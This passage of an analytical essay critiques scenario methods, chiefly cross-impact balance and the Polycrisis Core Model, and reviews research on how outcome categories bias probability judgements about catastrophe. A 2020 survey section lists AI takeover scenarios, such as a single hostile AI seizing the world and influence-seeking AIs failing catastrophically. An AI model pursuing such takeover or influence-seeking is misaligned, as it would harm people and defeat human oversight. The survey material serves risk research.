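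His evidence for the trend combines all three meanings of the word: more sovereign countries than ever before (power), more religious hatred (hostility), and more disputes over human rights (values). These need not change together. The United Nations had 191 members at the end of 2002 and 193 twenty years later, so by that measure power had hardly become more divided since the scenarios' best-known version appeared. If hatred has grown in the same period, the patchwork would be much more violent than if people had only come to disagree more about how to live.

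## Can a formal method find the categories instead of assuming them?

Planners who draw a scenario grid decide in advance which worlds it will contain. Two other methods, both more formal, start with many factors, combine them in every possible way, and discard the inconsistent combinations. If only a few remain and they resemble collapse, dystopia and flourishing, that would be some evidence that these categories reflect how the world works rather than the choices of the person who listed them.

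### Striking out what can't coexist

Morphological analysis is the simpler of the two methods. A researcher lists the factors, gives each a few possible values, and checks every pair of values for contradictions. The researcher then discards any combination that contains a contradictory pair.

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, applied it to Earth a thousand years from now to find examples of technology that astronomers might one day detect on other planets. Three of their factors describe global institutions: whether the economy has scarcity or plenty; whether one person, a few, everyone or nobody rules; and whether society is hierarchical or "distributed", meaning that people mostly deal with one another as equals. That makes 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations and 20 pairs of values. They scored each pair from 0 (inconsistent) to 3 (highly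 consistent) and kept the 12 that scored at least 2. Rejecting the other pairs, such as a single ruler with a distributed society, left three of the 16 combinations.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues described their scenarios using four archetypes from the futurist Jim Dator, who sorts images of the future by direction: growth rises, collapse falls, discipline holds steady, and transformation breaks with the previous path.

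| Economy | Who rules | Society | Archetype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | One | Hierarchical | Discipline or collapse |
| Scarcity | A few (closest to today) | Hierarchical | Growth or collapse |
| Plenty | Everyone | Distributed | Transformation |

They then did the same for technology, where five factors gave 360 combinations, of which eleven remained. They combined the two halves and merged similar cases, which left ten scenarios. Three hold steady without growth, two have collapsed into a stable state, one swings between growth and collapse, and four keep growing.

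The reduction from sixteen to three depends entirely on the researchers' judgements about pairs, so it is less of a discovery than it looks. Those judgements ruled out every world without rulers and every world in which resources are scarce and everyone shares power. Somebody who thinks that a poor democracy could last would restore at least one row to the table. The result also depends on the cut-off, since the researchers kept pairs of moderate consistency for institutions but only those with the highest score for technology. The method didn't find Dator's archetypes, because the researchers brought them in after the elimination. It could not have found extinction either, because the study covers only societies that are still functioning. Haqq-Misra and colleagues say outright that the ten scenarios carry no judgement about likelihood.

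Checking conditions in pairs can also miss contradictions that arise only when three are combined. A family might be able to afford any two of a car, a holiday and a new roof, but not all three. And the check only shows whether two conditions can coexist, not whether one makes the other more likely.

### Adding up influences

Cross-impact balance was designed to deal with influences of that kind. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed it in 2001. Experts choose a set of factors, or "descriptors", and give each one a few possible states. For every state of every descriptor, they then judge how far it promotes or hinders each state of every other descriptor, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. A scenario picks one state per descriptor. If $z_i$ is the state picked for descriptor $i$, the total support for state $l$ of descriptor $j$ is

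$$\theta_j(l) = \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}(z_i, l)$$

where $C_{ij}(z_i, l)$ is the experts' score for the influence of $z_i$ on $l$. The scenario is consistent if every descriptor is already in the state with the most support, or tied for the most.

*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates this with five people forming an opinion. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, so there are $3^5 = 243$ combinations, and only two are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same opinion, although neither directly influences the other. The method detected an effect that passes through other people, which checking each pair separately would have missed.

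A smaller example shows the arithmetic. It comes from *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026), a set of slides from the Cascade Institute, the Canadian research centre that the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon directs. The example has three descriptors and uses arbitrary scores. Each row is a cause and each column is an effect.

| | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | 3A | 3B | 3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
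| **1A** | | | 3 | −3 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| **1B** | | | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **2A** | 1 | −1 | | | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| **2B** | 0 | 0 | | | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **3A** | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| **3B** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| **3C** | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | | | |

In the scenario B, A, C, descriptor 1 is in state B, descriptor 2 in A and descriptor 3 in C. Adding up the rows 1B, 2A and 3C gives the support for every state.

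| Descriptor | Present state | Support for A | Support for B | Support for C | Gap to the best state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1 + 2 = 3 | −1 − 2 = −3 | | 6 |
| 2 | A | 1 + 0 = 1 | −1 + 0 = −1 | | 0 |
| 3 | C | 0 + 2 = 2 | −1 − 1 = −2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 |

Descriptors 1 and 3 are each in a state that gets less support than state A, so the scenario is inconsistent. The analyst needs a rule for what to change first.

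### The rule decides who goes where

Homer-Dixon uses the "local" rule, which changes only the descriptor with the largest gap. Descriptor 1 has a gap of 6 and descriptor 3 has a gap of 2. (His slide attributes the gap of 2 to descriptor 2, but the figures are those of descriptor 3.) So descriptor 1 moves to A, and the scenario becomes A, A, C. The sums are now 3 and −3 for each of descriptors 1 and 2, and 1, −3 and 2 for descriptor 3. Every descriptor is in its best-supported state, so the process stops.

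The "global" rule changes every inconsistent descriptor at once. The slides define this rule but don't apply it to the example, and working it through by hand gives a very different result. From B, A, C, descriptors 1 and 3 both move to A, which makes A, A, A. The support for descriptor 1 is then

$$\theta_1(A) = 1 - 3 = -2, \qquad \theta_1(B) = -1 + 3 = 2$$

so descriptor 1 should go back to B. Descriptor 3 has support of 1, −3 and 2, so it should go back to C. The next scenario is B, A, C again, and the pair repeats for ever.

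The matrix has a second consistent scenario, B, A, A, which the slides don't mention. The same hand calculation for all twelve combinations, leaving a descriptor where it is whenever two states tie, gives these totals:

| Where the combinations end up | Local rule | Global rule |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | 5 | 2 |
| B, A, A | 7 | 4 |
| Going round in the cycle | 0 | 6 |

Weimer-Jehle calls a resting point or a repeating cycle an attractor, and the set of combinations that lead to it, including the attractor itself, its basin. The number of combinations in a basin is its "weight". All the rules he considers produce the same consistent scenarios, but the weights can differ. In this example, 42% of the combinations lead to A, A, C under one rule and 17% under the other, even though the expert judgements are the same.

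Which rule is right depends on how the real system changes. Weimer-Jehle justifies the local rule by arguing that whatever is under the greatest pressure reacts first. That's plausible for a group of friends, but in a model that covers both governments and the climate, the part under the greatest pressure may be the slowest to react. For such cases, he offers another rule that has the analyst rank the descriptors by speed.

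### A model of the whole world

The Cascade Institute has applied the method to civilisation as a whole in its Polycrisis Core Model. "Polycrisis" refers to the idea that the world's crises have become causally entangled and make one another worse. The project's web page, *Polycrisis Core Model*, presents the model as a way to explore plausible futures for 2040.

The model has 11 descriptors: type of government, world order, violence, economy, inequality, energy, climate, health, food, transport and information technology. Each has three to five states, 45 in all, which makes 4,050,000 combinations. The team filled in 1,832 scores, one for each cell in which one descriptor could affect another, including the cells scored zero. The scores for the effect of any one state on any one descriptor must add up to zero, so the last score in each of these 450 groups follows from the others. That leaves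 1,382 free judgements. Luke Kemp, whose research on the lifespans of states bears on how long a tyranny could last, contributed to the judgements.

*Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) reports results from August 2025. Using the global rule, the team found eleven consistent combinations and sorted them into three groups. Nine formed "Illiberal Decline", a future of poverty, inequality, authoritarianism and violence. One was "Mad Max", in which states, economies and food production have failed. The last was the "Hope attractor", with strong democracies, little violence, low inequality and breakthroughs in clean energy and farming.

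By April 2026 the team had switched to an "allowed-local" rule. It works like the local rule but forbids jumps the team considers impossible, such as going from a high to a low burden of disease in one step. Homer-Dixon presented a further version in *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* in August 2026, with new names for the groups and a separate "High-tech Autocracy" group.

| | August 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
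|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent combinations | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Drawn to Hope | 11,118 | 51,733 | about 67,000 |
| Drawn to collapse ("Mad Max" at first) | 539,844 | 688,451 | 677,000 |
| Drawn to gradual decline | 3,039,291 (nine attractors together) | 1,674,576 (the "Illiberal blocs" attractor alone) | about 1.8 million ("Deterioration") |

Hope's share of all the combinations was 0.3% in the first version, 1.3% in the second and 1.7% in the third. In a November 2025 webinar, held between versions, Homer-Dixon put it at about 100,000 combinations, or 2.5%, according to *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), a sympathetic blog report. He also said there that the succession rules "make a difference to outcomes", which is an understatement if they caused even part of a ninefold change.

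Changes to the rule may not have caused all of the difference in results. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the Hope attractor kept the same eleven states, apart from a new name for the energy breakthrough, but its total impact score rose from 81 to 85. That score adds up the support for every state in the scenario, so it depends only on the judgements in the matrix. The team must therefore have revised its judgements as well as its rule, and the published totals don't show how much each change contributed to the difference. The drop from 11 attractors to 10 must also come from revised judgements, since changing the rule cannot remove a consistent scenario.

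The Hope and Mad Max scenarios have been kept in every revision so far, though Mad Max's energy supply changed from a shrunken low-carbon system in the first version to mostly fossil fuels in the second.

### Nine attractors or four?

The team's output for August 2025 gives each attractor a "consistency value", which measures how stable it is. The value is the smallest margin, across all descriptors, between the chosen state and the best alternative. The Hope attractor has a value of 2, Mad Max has 1, and all nine attractors in Illiberal Decline have 0. A value of 0 means that at least one descriptor is tied, so a one-point change to a single judgement (and a balancing change elsewhere) could make that attractor disappear.

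If one compares the nine line by line, they turn out to be four patterns with small variations.

| Pattern | What differs within it | Attractors | Combinations drawn in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival blocs, with civil or proxy wars | Warming of 2.5–4°C, or of more than 4°C | 2 | 1,490,084 |
| Fragmented world order, still dependent on fossil fuels | Warming of 2.5–4°C, or of more than 4°C | 2 | 1,198,741 |
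| Fragmented world order, past the peak of oil and gas | Non-state violence, civil or proxy war, or international war | 3 | 178,868 |
| Rival blocs, with international war | Illiberal democracy or strong autocracy | 2 | 171,598 |

Within each pattern, the attractors differ in a single descriptor. The states that descriptor takes must be equally supported, because the other ten descriptors are the same in each attractor. So the eleven attractors of 2025 amount to six distinct futures. By the same measure, the bad futures that draw in three quarters of all the combinations were the most delicately balanced in the model.

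The team instead measures stability by the total impact score, which it treats as the depth of a basin. By this measure, Mad Max is the deepest basin in 2025, at 116, and Hope is the second deepest. But a scenario with a high total can still contain one weakly supported descriptor. In the three-descriptor example, A, A, C has a total of 8 and a smallest margin of 1, while B, A, A has a total of 5 and a smallest margin of 2. Which is more stable depends on whether a shock affects every descriptor slightly or one descriptor strongly.

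The method found the eleven combinations, given the team's descriptors, states and scores. The team then made the three groups by deciding that nine of the combinations were similar enough to count as one. One of those nine already combined a strong autocracy with a managed rollout of information technology, so the High-tech Autocracy of 2026 may partly be an old member of Illiberal Decline under a separate name. The team also chose the descriptors. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains an earlier design with ten descriptors and four states of global governance, whereas the later model has eleven descriptors and five states.

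No descriptor has a state for human extinction, so the model could not have produced an extinction scenario. There is also no state for a tyranny that uses advanced AI to make itself permanent, unless one of the three states for the speed and style of information technology rollout covers it.

### Basin size and probability

In 2025 the team described its attractors as "the world's most probable futures". The basin sizes, such as 0.3% for Hope and 13% for Mad Max, are shares of the four million combinations. They can't be read as probabilities, because nothing in the method makes each combination equally likely. Most of the combinations are worlds that nobody expects, such as a great-power war alongside a multilateral order, low inequality and thriving farms.

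The count also depends on how finely the team divides each descriptor into states. Suppose an analyst takes the small matrix and splits state A of descriptor 3 into two states with identical causes and effects. The imagined world is the same, but there are now 16 combinations instead of 12. Under the local rule, the basin of B, A, A grows from 7 of 12 (58%) to 11 of 16 (69%), and B, A, A becomes two tied attractors, much like the pairs in Illiberal Decline.

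*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026), which applies the same method, warns that the method's "consistency" is not the consistency of a joint probability distribution. It describes the method, when used honestly, as "structured expert judgement stepped through time on a thin cross-impact scaffold". That description also seems fair for the Polycrisis Core Model.

For forecasting, the most relevant combination is the one the world is in now. In the August 2026 version, it leads to Deterioration unless people intervene, and Homer-Dixon is now studying how they might. Each of the 67,000 combinations that lead to Hope is a possible target for 2040. In April, when the count was roughly 50,000, he reported that one of them was only two "material" and two "social" steps from the present. Looking for such routes is a better use of the model than counting basins. But a step is only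 a move between neighbouring states on the team's list, and one step in transport may be far easier than one step in the type of government.

### What the scores assume

In Weimer-Jehle's examples, a score of 3 means a strong influence, but in the Polycrisis Core Model it means high confidence that there is an influence in that direction. A team might be certain that a clean-energy breakthrough slightly reduces the burden of disease, but unsure whether a failure of states would trigger a war between great powers. The first judgement would then count for more in the sums, even if the second effect would be a hundred times larger. A zero can mean that there is no effect, that opposing effects cancel out, or that the team doesn't know.

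Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, give each cell of their matrix a score for the influence and a separate code for confidence. Their model, which covers Germany's energy transition, had not been peer reviewed. They run it 10,000 times, drawing each score at random from a range that is wider where confidence is lower. They also add random shocks to the matrix and measure how often a scenario stays consistent. The same measure for the Hope attractor would be more useful than the size of its basin, because it would show whether Hope depends on a few doubtful scores. It still wouldn't give the probability of a good future.

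The Cascade team expects the errors in its scores to be generally unbiased, so that they tend to cancel out. This assumption is the main concern, because the same people made all the judgements and may lean the same way throughout. Suppose they believe, as many people do, that good things go together. In a simplified version with one good and one bad state per descriptor, suppose they score every good state as adding one point to every other good state, and every bad state as adding one point to every other bad state. Each state in the all-good world then gets ten points from the ten others, as does each state in the all-bad world, so both worlds are attractors however the real world works.

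A model whose scores already contain the belief that good things go together can't be evidence for that belief. It may be true, since democracy, peace and prosperity have often occurred in the same countries. In April 2026 Homer-Dixon wrote that the Hope attractor "is neither speculative nor aspirational", since it emerges from nearly two thousand judgements about causes. This shows that the judgements are compatible with a stable good world, but not whether such a world would be stable outside the matrix. The compatibility is still a real result, since the judgements might have been incompatible with such a world. Nor are the details simply a wish list, since the planet warms by 2.5 to 4°C even in the Hope attractor.

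### A second matrix, from Claude

As an unusual check for its August 2026 version, the team taught Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how the Polycrisis Core Model works and asked it to produce its own scores with justifications. Claude returned a complete matrix eight hours later. Forty per cent of its scores were identical to the team's, and 86% were within one point. Claude's matrix had six attractors. Five were bad, and the sixth was nearly the same as Hope.

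The team's agreement figures, including the 86%, don't mean much until they are compared with the agreement expected by chance. On a seven-point scale with many scores near zero, two scorers will often come close by luck. Suppose both give 0 to 40% of the cells, 1 or −1 to another 40%, 2 or −2 to 14%, and 3 or −3 to the rest, with positive and negative scores equally common. If they assigned these scores to cells at random, they would match exactly in about 25% of cells and come within a point in about 64%. These proportions are invented for illustration.

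Agreement beyond chance would be weak evidence too, because Claude isn't an independent expert. It used the team's descriptors and states after the team had explained the model to it, and it learned about the world from much the same books and articles that the team relies on. If the belief that good things go together is common in that literature, both matrices will reflect it. Ross and Ross's panel has the same weakness to a greater degree, because a single language model plays all five experts. They instruct the experts to argue, but the disagreements all come from that one model. They mention that a different model could play each expert, which would help a little.

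The exercise did test whether the Hope attractor depends on a few particular scores. It probably doesn't, because something like Hope still appeared even though Claude's scores differed from the team's in about 1,100 cells, and by two points or more in roughly 250 of them. The number of attractors fell from ten to six, which is another reason not to give that number much weight.

### Who decides that Hope is good?

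The team assigned every state a wellbeing score from 0 to 4. It plots each attractor by adding up the scores of its five social descriptors and those of its six material ones. Applied to three attractors of April 2026, the published scores give these totals:

| Attractor | Social wellbeing (out of 20) | Material wellbeing (out of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | 19 | 22 |
| Illiberal blocs | 7 | 10 |
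| Mad Max | 1 | 6 |

These scores don't affect which combinations are stable, but they do affect how the results look, including which attractors lie close enough together to share a name. Some of the scores are contestable. "Thick global governance" gets the full 4 points, more than any other world order, although it is roughly what Bostrom fears as a single point of failure. Guided economic growth gets 4 and managed contraction only 2, which people who want a smaller economy for the planet's sake would reverse. Transport counts as much as violence. Hope is preferable to Mad Max without any scoring, but the ranking of the futures between them depends on the scores.

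Charbonneau and Giguère (2025), in *The Polycrisis and the Uncertainty Possibility Space*, criticise the team's wider research programme on similar grounds, though they are responding to an earlier paper on the concept of polycrisis and don't discuss the model. They argue that Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and their co-authors underplay the politics of their claims and the depth of the uncertainty, and that a theory of crisis management leaves open what future the management should serve. They recommend methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty. The wellbeing scores are one answer to the question of what future to serve, but a small team chose that answer on everyone's behalf.

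The attractors also fit the usual outcome categories only loosely. Mad Max resembles a collapse and Hope resembles flourishing, but Illiberal Decline is closer to a worse version of the present than to an inescapable dystopia. None of them is permanent in the sense that an existential catastrophe requires. The scores describe influences in 2040, and an attractor is a state that those influences sustain as long as they stay the same. Homer-Dixon called succession "an analogue of time" in the webinar, but its steps have no fixed length, so a chain of five could take five years or fifty. A world in the deepest basin could still have, say, a 10% chance per century of leaving it because of a new technology, a plague or a generation with different ideas, and the model doesn't estimate that chance.

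### Open to correction

Homer-Dixon's main argument for the method is that outsiders can check it. *World3*, the 1972 global model he compares with his own, runs on differential equations that few people can read. It also needs measured quantities, so it leaves out most of politics. Anyone who can add can follow a cross-impact matrix. Readers who think that failing states would not break up the world order can change that score and see how the results change, using a standalone program called ScenarioWizard. The team admits that its members' values influence their judgements and that it can't represent every worldview. It hopes that other research groups and communities will build their own versions.

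This is a good argument, and everything a reader can check by hand in the August 2025 results, including the ties, supports it. It depends on the team publishing the reasons for its scores as well as the scores. The webinar report mentions 200 pages of these reasons, but in April 2026 Homer-Dixon wrote that they and the current matrix were still to be released.

In November 2025 the team was preparing a paper for *Nature*, but by early October 2026 no peer-reviewed account or detailed outside critique of the model seems to have appeared. Having a rival team fill in the same matrix without seeing the Cascade Institute's scores would be a much harder test than using Claude was. Ideally, that team would include people who disagree about whether good things go together.

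## Do scenario categories distort judgements of likelihood?

Splitting one state of a cross-impact model into two changes the sizes of its basins, even though the imagined world stays the same. People's probability judgements also depend on how outcomes are described. Psychologists have found that a future tends to seem likelier when somebody tells it as a story or breaks it into several kinds. Outcome typologies constantly present futures in these ways, so risk estimates based on them may partly reflect the choice of categories.

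### When the story seems likelier than its ending

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether forecasters respect this rule. Their subjects were 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group's average estimate was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14% (both are geometric means).

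They found the same pattern among 245 Canadian students, who put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The second group's version also mentioned a way relations might break down, which the first group may not have thought of. People can reasonably raise an estimate after hearing of a plausible route, so perhaps the first group's figure was too low. That defence doesn't work when the same person answers both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. When the researchers asked other students for numbers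 out of 100 men instead of percentages, only 25% made the mistake, and only 11% did when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

Stories about the long-run future have the features that produce this error. "A terrorist releases a virus, governments set up an emergency authority, and the authority never gives up its powers" can easily seem likelier than "a permanent dystopia begins this century", although the first is only one way for the second to happen. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios favour outcomes that need a chain of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose a dystopia needs six steps, each with an 80% chance of following the last, while a collapse could come from any of thirty independent causes with a 1% chance each. The probabilities are practically the same:

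$$0.8^6 \approx 26\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 26\%$$

The dystopia makes a good story in which every step sounds plausible. The collapse is a list of thirty things that probably won't happen.

### Breaking a category into kinds

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler explained such results by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. A description $H$ gets a certain amount of support, $s(H)$, from whatever evidence and examples it brings to mind. The judged probability of $H$ rather than an alternative $A$ is

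$$P(H, A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)}$$

A more detailed description usually brings more to mind, which increases its support. In one experiment by Tversky and Koehler, students estimated on average that natural causes account for 58% of American deaths. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. To test whether students had taken the longer list as a hint from the researchers, Tversky and Koehler had people use the last digit of their own phone number to decide which family size to judge, so the choice carried no information. The estimated percentages of couples with each number of children still added up to more than 100%.

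Suppose "an inescapable dystopia" has a support of 1 and "any other future" has a support of 9, which gives dystopia a judged probability of 10%. Replacing the first description with Ord's undesired, enforced and desired dystopias might raise its support to 1.8 and the judged probability to $1.8/10.8$, or 17%. Spelling out the other futures instead might raise their support from 9 to 14, which would lower the judged probability of dystopia to $1/15$, or 7%. The numbers are invented, but the theory predicts the direction of both changes, and neither involves new evidence about dystopias.

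People make similar errors in practical settings. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, participants read descriptions of three patients and assessed a set of diagnoses for each, of which exactly one could be right. Their probabilities added up to more than 100% for every patient, whether they answered in words or in numbers, and the excess was larger when the list of diagnoses was longer. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100%, whereas support theory implies that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to exactly 100%. So one can't correct a set of estimates by assuming that they are all too high.

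The political psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the experiments closest to this subject and reported them in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts to judge how likely various futures were for Canada, including its break-up, and for Japan, and had them work through detailed scenarios leading to those futures. The scenarios made the futures they described seem more likely, but the experts didn't lower their estimates for the other futures enough, so their probabilities added up to more than one.

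The experts most affected were the ones Tetlock otherwise trusted most, the "foxes", who draw on many ideas, unlike "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. The same openness made foxes easier to persuade with a story. Researchers who study the long-run future probably include many foxes, since the subject attracts people who enjoy imagining unfamiliar worlds.

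Rescaling the estimates to add up to 100% doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose someone begins with 15% for collapse, 10% for dystopia and 75% for flourishing. After an afternoon of considering scenarios, most of them about tyranny, they give 30%, 40% and 80%, which total 150%. Dividing each by 1.5 gives 20%, 27% and 53%. These add up to 100%, but the estimate for dystopia is still nearly three times the original.

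### Equal shares

Even probabilities that add up to 100% can depend on how the possibilities are divided into categories. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people typically start by giving every category on a list the same probability, then adjust for what they know, but not by enough. They call the result partition dependence. Across five studies, they found it for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible too.

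Someone who knew nothing about the future and assigned equal probability to collapse, dystopia and flourishing would put the chance of a bad future at two thirds. If the list had three kinds of dystopia instead of one, the same person would put the chance at four fifths, even though only the list had changed.

Few people know nothing at all, so a realistic model has to mix the equal share with what the person believes. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, use a model of this kind, which adds together the support for an event and a term for the assumption that all the categories are equally likely. A simple version is

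$$J = w\,\frac{k}{n} + (1-w)\,b$$

where $J$ is the probability the person states, $b$ is what they would say if the list had no influence, $n$ is the number of categories on the list, $k$ is how many of those belong to the outcome in question, and $w$ is the weight of the equal share. Take the person who believes in a 15% chance of collapse (with extinction included), a 10% chance of dystopia and a 75% chance of flourishing, and let $w$ be 0.4. That value is purely illustrative. With three categories, the stated chance of dystopia is

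$$0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.6 \times 0.10 \approx 19\%$$

and with dystopia split into three kinds, so that there are five categories, the three kinds together get

$$0.4 \times \tfrac{3}{5} + 0.6 \times 0.10 = 30\%$$

The table gives the results for four lists.

| Categories offered | Bad futures, by equal shares alone | Stated chance of dystopia | Stated chance of any bad future |
|---|---|---|---|
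| Catastrophe, flourishing | 50% | – | 35% |
| Collapse, dystopia, flourishing | 67% | 19% | 42% |
| Collapse, three kinds of dystopia, flourishing | 80% | 30% | 47% |
| Collapse, dystopia, three kinds of flourishing | 40% | 14% | 31% |

This person believes that 25% of futures are bad, but every list makes their estimate seem higher. The last row distorts it least, because it divides the good futures as finely as the third row divides the bad ones. Existential-risk researchers have written far more about kinds of catastrophe than about kinds of success, so their lists usually resemble the third row. Typologies that leave flourishing as a single leftover category therefore tend to raise estimates of risk, at least among people who lean towards giving each category an equal share of the probability.

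The evidence for this effect is decent but weaker than it once looked. In a 2003 paper, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich changed only the wording of a question. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, while "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven. In one study, only 73 people read part of a recommendation letter and then estimated a job candidate's chances. Their median estimate was 40% with the first kind of wording and 23% with the second.

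Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, preregistered their methods and criteria and repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans. They call the replication mostly successful. According to Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, seven of the eleven effects were in the original direction but smaller, and only one matched the original size. The one study that Ding and Feldman could not consistently confirm was about choices. In the 2003 original, people were about twice as likely to take a risky bet when the wording suggested two possibilities. A list of categories may therefore change people's probability estimates more than their choices.

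Letting people give a range instead of a single figure doesn't solve the problem. Two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that untrained people's upper and lower estimates also depended on how the possibilities were divided, even though a range would have let them avoid assigning equal probabilities to each category.

### Estimates of existential risk

Much of the writing on the size of existential risk depends on judgements of this kind. SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods behind such claims in a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024). They found that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, with no direct reference to specific data, models or arguments. These included every source they reviewed on the danger from AI. The organisers of the informal poll that gave a 19% median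 for extinction this century warned that "unpacking bias" probably affected the result.

One method in the review relies on categories by design. An assessor imagines a scenario that ends in extinction, judges how much of the space of possible futures it represents, and repeats this until no substantial scenarios remain. Assessors who imagine twenty ways for humanity to die out and only two ways for it to survive will find it hard to keep those counts from influencing the total probability they assign to extinction.

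A survey from August 2020 shows what one can and can't learn from such figures. Its organisers invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among six explanations:

- a single hostile AI quickly takes over the world;
- many AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough;
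- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about;
- a war made worse by AI;
- deliberate misuse;
- anything else.

The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for the last option. The corresponding means were 15% to 18% and 25%. An equal share of six options is 16.7%, so the averages closely resemble guesses by people who had no idea which outcome was more likely. Respondents' low confidence, a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, also suggests this.

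The averages are flat largely because the researchers disagreed with one another. Their individual answers were less even. Each scenario had at least one supporter who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave some scenario 5% or less. In the model, nobody can state a probability below $w/n$, where $w$ is the weight on equal shares and $n$ is the number of scenarios, so a 5% answer on a list of six means that $w$ is at most 0.3. If the model is right, most respondents were therefore less influenced by equal shares than the imaginary person in the table.

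One result remains ambiguous, however. The first three explanations all involve AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and the median respondent gave them a combined 50%. Three options out of six would get exactly 50% by equal shares. If the organisers had merged the three into one option and offered four options in all, its equal share would have been 25%. A respondent with a genuine belief of 50% and a $w$ of 0.3 would then have answered

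$$0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 42.5\%$$

The survey can't show whether such a drop would have happened, because all respondents saw the same six options. Their answers also date from 2020, so they don't show what these researchers think now.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more elaborate exercise in 2022, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and about 0.4%.

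The categories can't easily explain that gap, since both groups answered the same questions. There is also little sign of unpacking. The superforecasters' medians for extinction through AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to less than half a percentage point, below their median of 1% for all causes. Medians needn't add up, and the total also covers other causes, but if naming the causes had greatly inflated their estimates, we would expect the sum to exceed the total. A yes-or-no question has an equal share of 50%, so in the model an answer of 1% implies that $w$ is at most 0.02. Either these forecasters hardly used equal shares, or the simple model fails for very small probabilities.

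The form of the question can affect estimates in other ways. In a related survey of the public, the Institute found that the median estimate of extinction risk from AI fell from a few per cent to less than one in a million when people answered in odds and saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. These people were not superforecasters, but a change of that size makes it doubtful that they had a particular probability in mind beforehand.

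A 2025 follow-up scored the tournament's short-range forecasts. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to how worried they were about the long run. Their track records therefore don't show whether 1% or 6% is nearer the truth. The tournament also provides no evidence about dystopia, because its questions covered only extinction and catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity.

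### Separating belief from the list

Researchers could measure the effect of the categories by giving different lists to randomly chosen halves of the same group. Suppose one half sees three categories and gives dystopia 19.3% on average, and the other half sees five and gives its three kinds a combined 30%. The equal shares are 33.3% and 60%, so

$$w = \frac{30 - 19.3}{60 - 33.3} \approx 0.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad b = \frac{19.3 - 0.4 \times 33.3}{0.6} \approx 10\%$$

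This calculation recovers the original belief in the worked example. It assumes that the two lists describe the same futures and that people learn nothing from reading about the kinds of dystopia. The second assumption is doubtful for the same reason that the Poland result was hard to interpret.

Another approach is to ask every question in the same form and use the differences between answers. Clemen and Ulu propose a correction based on a regularity in their model, and report preliminary evidence that it works. A similar calculation uses only two-way questions, so the equal share is always 50%. With a $w$ of 0.4, the person in the example would put dystopia at 26% and "collapse or dystopia" at 35%. Both answers include 20 points from the equal share, so subtracting the first from the second leaves 9 points for collapse. Similar subtractions leave 6 points for dystopia and 45 for flourishing.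 Scaling these up to total 100% gives 15%, 10% and 75%, which are the person's original beliefs.

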